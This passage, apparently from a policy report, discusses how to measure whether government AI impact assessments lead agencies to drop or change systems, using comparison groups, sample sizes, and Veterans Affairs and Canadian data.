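Public lists of AI systems can hide the effect of assessments, because officials may drop a project before listing it. Suppose agencies propose 100 systems, and the prospect of an assessment leads them to abandon 20 and redesign 30. The remaining 80 are listed and stay on the list. Someone counting withdrawals would find none and conclude that assessments do nothing. The count can also overstate the effect of assessments if an agency retires a tool near an assessment deadline because the tool was too expensive.

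A convincing study would need a comparison group and a record of every proposal and its planned safeguards from when someone first requests funding. A government could require impact assessments in a random half of its offices this year and in the rest next year, then compare how many proposals each half drops, delays or changes. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% would take about 435 proposals in each half. The US government reports only about 430 high-impact uses in total, so a study in one country could probably detect only a larger effect.

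Existing data could give a partial answer sooner. If Veterans Affairs also withdrew 4% of its lower-risk systems in the months around April 2026, the deadline probably made little difference. The comparison would need to use the labels systems had in January, before any relabelling. In Canada, researchers could check whether project scores cluster just below 50%, where the heavier duties of level III begin. A cluster would mean departments were responding to the rules, either by making their systems safer or by adjusting their answers. Drafts of the questionnaires might show which they did.

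Researchers should count harm as well as withdrawals, because dropping a system doesn't help people if the agency returns to something worse. The benefits office is too small to run an experiment on assessments, but it can keep a dated copy of its plan from before the assessment began. If that plan had no second reader and the approved version does, a later auditor can ask who added one and why.
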